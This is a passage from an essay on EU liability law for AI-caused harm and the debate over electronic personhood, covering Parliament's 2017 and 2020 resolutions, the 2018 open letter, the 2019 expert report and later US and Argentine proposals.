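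The directive also eases the burden of proof that had worried Kerikmäe's group. If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the producer refuses. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The producer can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, unless a member state chooses to remove that defence.

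If the grocery company's robot went on the market in 2027, the cyclist would therefore have a much better claim against its producer. She could ask for the records of what the software had learned, and she might not need to prove every technical step. The older directive would apply to a robot that went on the market in 2025, even if the accident happened in 2027.

The new directive does not determine what the grocery company owes the cyclist. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims with fault-based claims, including claims against users. It would have made evidence about high-risk systems easier to obtain and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. Claims against users therefore remain largely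 a matter for national law. Without an attribution rule or strict liability of the kind Kerikmäe's group discussed, the cyclist could still receive no compensation if the robot was not defective and the company had been careful.

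## How does this position compare with the European Parliament's electronic persons?

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider, among other options, giving the most advanced robots their own legal status. No robot gained any status as a result. In most areas only the Commission can propose EU legislation, so the resolution was a formal request that the Commission could decline.

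Electronic personhood is the last of six options in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Parliament wanted the Commission to examine the implications of "all possible legal solutions" before it drafted a law. This option would create a status "in the long run" under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also cover robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties, which is close to what Pihl calls legal agenthood. Parliament wrote that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

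Parliament was thinking of machines with bodies. It wanted a common definition of a smart robot to include, among other features, "at least a minor physical support". Sophia might have qualified, but VITAL, the investment program with a vote, would not have, and neither would most AI agents that companies use today.

### Insurance, a fund and a register

Members thought that existing law worked when a victim could trace the harm to a person who should have foreseen and avoided it. They doubted that it would work for robots that learn from their own experience, because the victim might be unable to identify anyone who had to pay. They had similar doubts about machines that choose their own business partners and negotiate contracts.

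The first option was compulsory insurance, which producers or owners would buy much as car owners do. Members noted that traffic insurance covers human mistakes, whereas robot insurance would have to cover everyone in the chain from manufacturer to user. A compensation fund would pay when there was no insurance. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to the fund might receive limited liability in return. Parliament left it to the Commission to work out whether to have one general fund or one for each category of robot, and whether people should pay once or throughout the robot's life.

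Each robot would also have a registration number in an EU register. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund, the contributors and the limit on what the fund would pay for property damage.

Limited liability should worry victims most, but Parliament said the future law should not restrict compensation solely because a non-human agent caused the harm, except in cases of property damage. A €25,000 cap on an injured cyclist's claim would be hard to reconcile with that safeguard.

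None of these measures requires an electronic person, and Parliament itself listed the special status as a separate option.

### The case for the status and the 2018 open letter

Electronic personhood is attractive because the victim would know whom to sue. She would claim against the registered robot and be paid from its fund, leaving the companies to argue about how to divide the cost. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* describes a version in which the status is largely symbolic. The robot would represent the combined responsibilities of its users, producers and other relevant parties, and a register would identify them. On this view, the status is meant to keep people answerable for a machine and has little to do with robot rights.

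This version is easier to defend than making the robot itself liable, but the people behind the robot still pay. Strict liability with recourse would have much the same result.

Nathalie Nevejans, who taught law at the University of Artois in France, feared that the Commission would adopt electronic personhood in its first communication on AI and robotics. She wrote an open letter to show that the Commission should avoid creating an electronic person, and asked colleagues to sign it (*Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, 2018). By April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medical science and ethics had signed. According to Euronews (2018), they called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and thought that science fiction and sensational press announcements had distorted Parliament's view of robots.

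The signatories rejected three existing models for the status. If lawmakers modelled it on the natural person, robots might acquire human rights, which the signatories thought would conflict with European human rights law. The company model assumes that humans direct the company and act for it, and the trust model also ultimately requires a human.

The objection about companies is the most persuasive of these. The human rights objection is weaker as a reply to Parliament, which had asked about paying for damage and proposed no human rights for robots. Still, the resolution did not say which rights an electronic person would have, so the signatories had some reason to worry.

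Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who signed the letter, had a more practical concern. He told Raconteur that the status could let companies "slime out of their responsibilities" to consumers and victims. This is Pihl's scapegoat problem, and it is a fair criticism of the 2017 resolution, which included the option of limited liability.

At a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018, the lawyer Sybe de Vries also questioned whether the Union had the power to give robots legal personality. Other speakers pointed out that people could still trace human involvement in what robots did. *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a participant's account of the seminar on the RENFORCE Blog, points out a difficulty with Parliament's definition of autonomy as the ability to take and carry out decisions without external control. Even the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which cells on a grid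 switch on and off by simple rules, could be said to take decisions. The participant later signed the letter, which had 257 signatories by 8 June.

### What the Commission's experts concluded

The Commission did not propose electronic persons. It set up an independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* in November 2019. The experts saw no need to make autonomous systems legal persons in order to settle who pays for harm. They thought that harm from even fully autonomous technology generally comes from risks that the law can attribute to existing people or companies. Where it does not, they preferred new laws directed at individuals to creating a new kind of legal person.

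The experts illustrated the point with a driverless car that is liable in place of its operator. Somebody would have to insure the car or give it assets. If the money ran out, victims would try to recover the rest from whoever benefited from the car, as creditors sometimes do with the owners of a company. They called this "piercing the electronic veil". If the car had enough money to pay the compensation that existing liability and insurance rules provide, its legal personality would be "a mere formality".

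This is a strong argument against the claim that victims need electronic persons. It does not rule out other reasons for giving AI legal status, such as making contracts easier, and the experts did not claim that it did. They expressly took no position on company law, including whether an AI could sit on a board.

Instead, they recommended strict liability for the operator of technology that is used in public places and can typically cause significant harm. The operator is whoever benefits from the technology and controls its risk. If there are several operators, the one with the most control should be liable, and that might be the company that keeps updating the software. The experts named delivery robots as likely candidates for strict liability, so the cyclist injured by the grocery company's robot would probably not have had to prove carelessness.

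They also said that an operator who uses a machine in place of an employee or other helper should be as responsible for it as for a human helper. Courts would judge the machine's performance by the human standard until machines did the job better than people, and would then compare it with other available machines. This rule allows for AI that outperforms humans without making it a legal person.

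The experts kept two of the ideas Parliament had proposed alongside electronic persons. They thought compulsory insurance was suitable where harm was likely to be frequent or severe and operators might be unable to pay. They also thought compensation funds could help victims who were entitled to money but could not collect it.

Their conclusions did not bind the Commission. In January 2020 Dirk Staudenmayer, a Commission official, stressed that the report was not the Commission's official line. It still had no position on the matter, according to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

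### Parliament's change of direction

Parliament returned to the subject on 20 October 2020 in its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, in which members stated that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". They also drafted a regulation for the Commission to propose. Its introduction said that any changes to the law should start by making clear that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

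Members still thought, as in 2017, that it could be impossible to trace a harmful action to a particular human decision. But their answer now was to hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk, whether or not anyone can trace the exact cause.

Under the draft, operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and need insurance. Other operators would be liable unless they could show they had taken proper care. Members rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme. The Commission never proposed the regulation in that form.

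A blog post from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, criticised the change. It asked why members were so opposed to legal personality when Parliament had accepted that AI was an important and lasting problem that needed a new legal framework. But a new legal framework does not have to create a new legal person, and Parliament put the new duties on operators instead.

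### Where the article stands

Kerikmäe and colleagues reached the same conclusion as the expert group and Parliament in the same autumn, but mostly for different reasons. They relied on how far AI was from human beings and on the rights that might follow from its obligations, while the expert group and Parliament argued mainly that existing people and companies could be made to pay. Kerikmäe had worked on the latter approach in Estonia, so the two approaches are compatible, but the article's abstract does not use it.

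The difference would matter if AI came to resemble human beings much more closely. That would weaken the article's first reason, but the expert group could still say that the AI's operator should pay. The expert group's reason would weaken if AI systems began to operate with no identifiable person controlling or benefiting from them.

The experts also disagreed with the article about obligations and rights. They thought a legal personality could in theory consist only of obligations, but that it would be of little practical use because civil liability requires assets. To make the liability meaningful, an AI would have to be able to acquire its own assets, and lawmakers would then have to decide how it could enter into transactions. Like the article, the experts therefore expected duties to bring some legal powers, but these powers concerned money and contracts and were very different from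 human rights.

The article's abstract does not mention Parliament. Pihl discusses it in his thesis and concludes that the EU opposed personhood but favoured considering a separate category. His conclusion gives too much weight to Parliament's 2017 request, which only asked the Commission to study an option. The Commission had not adopted that option, and the expert group had advised against legal personality seven months before Pihl defended the thesis, in a report missing from his list of references.

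Pihl also quoted a draft by Parliament's legal affairs committee, not the adopted resolution. The draft asked whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or needed a new category with its own "rights and duties". The adopted text keeps the question of a new category but omits the list and the reference to rights and duties. Pihl was more accurate earlier in the thesis, where he wrote that the EU saw no need for such a status "at the moment". Parliament said the same four months after his defence.

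### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Outside the EU institutions, the question is still open. Baeyaert's 2025 proposal for limited recognition of AI cautiously develops the idea of the electronic person. It keeps humans ultimately accountable, as the open letter's signatories wanted, but rejects the article's assumption that a legal status must lead to rights that people are unwilling to grant.

Javier Milei's "non-human corporations", which he proposed for Argentina in June 2026, depart further from the article's position. Comparing AI to corporations makes its likeness to human beings largely irrelevant, but it does not remove the expert group's objection. Someone would still have to fund the corporation, and its creditors would still look to a human being for payment when the money ran out.

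Some American lawmakers want to rule out AI personhood altogether. A 2024 Utah law, House Bill 249, forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, animals, plants, land and bodies of water. This resembles the article's distinction between members of the human species and everything else, and it has the same weakness, because companies are not human but are still legal persons in Utah. In September 2025, Ohio legislators introduced House Bill 469, which combined a ban on AI personhood with a declaration that AI systems are not sentient. The declaration is close to the article's point about distance from humans, but it turns a judgement about the AI of 2020 into a rule for later AI.

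Pope Leo XIV also opposes legal personhood for AI. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or personhood risked obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. His reluctance to grant rights matches the article's position, but his warning about responsibility is closer to Sharkey's. That warning would apply equally to very capable and primitive AI.
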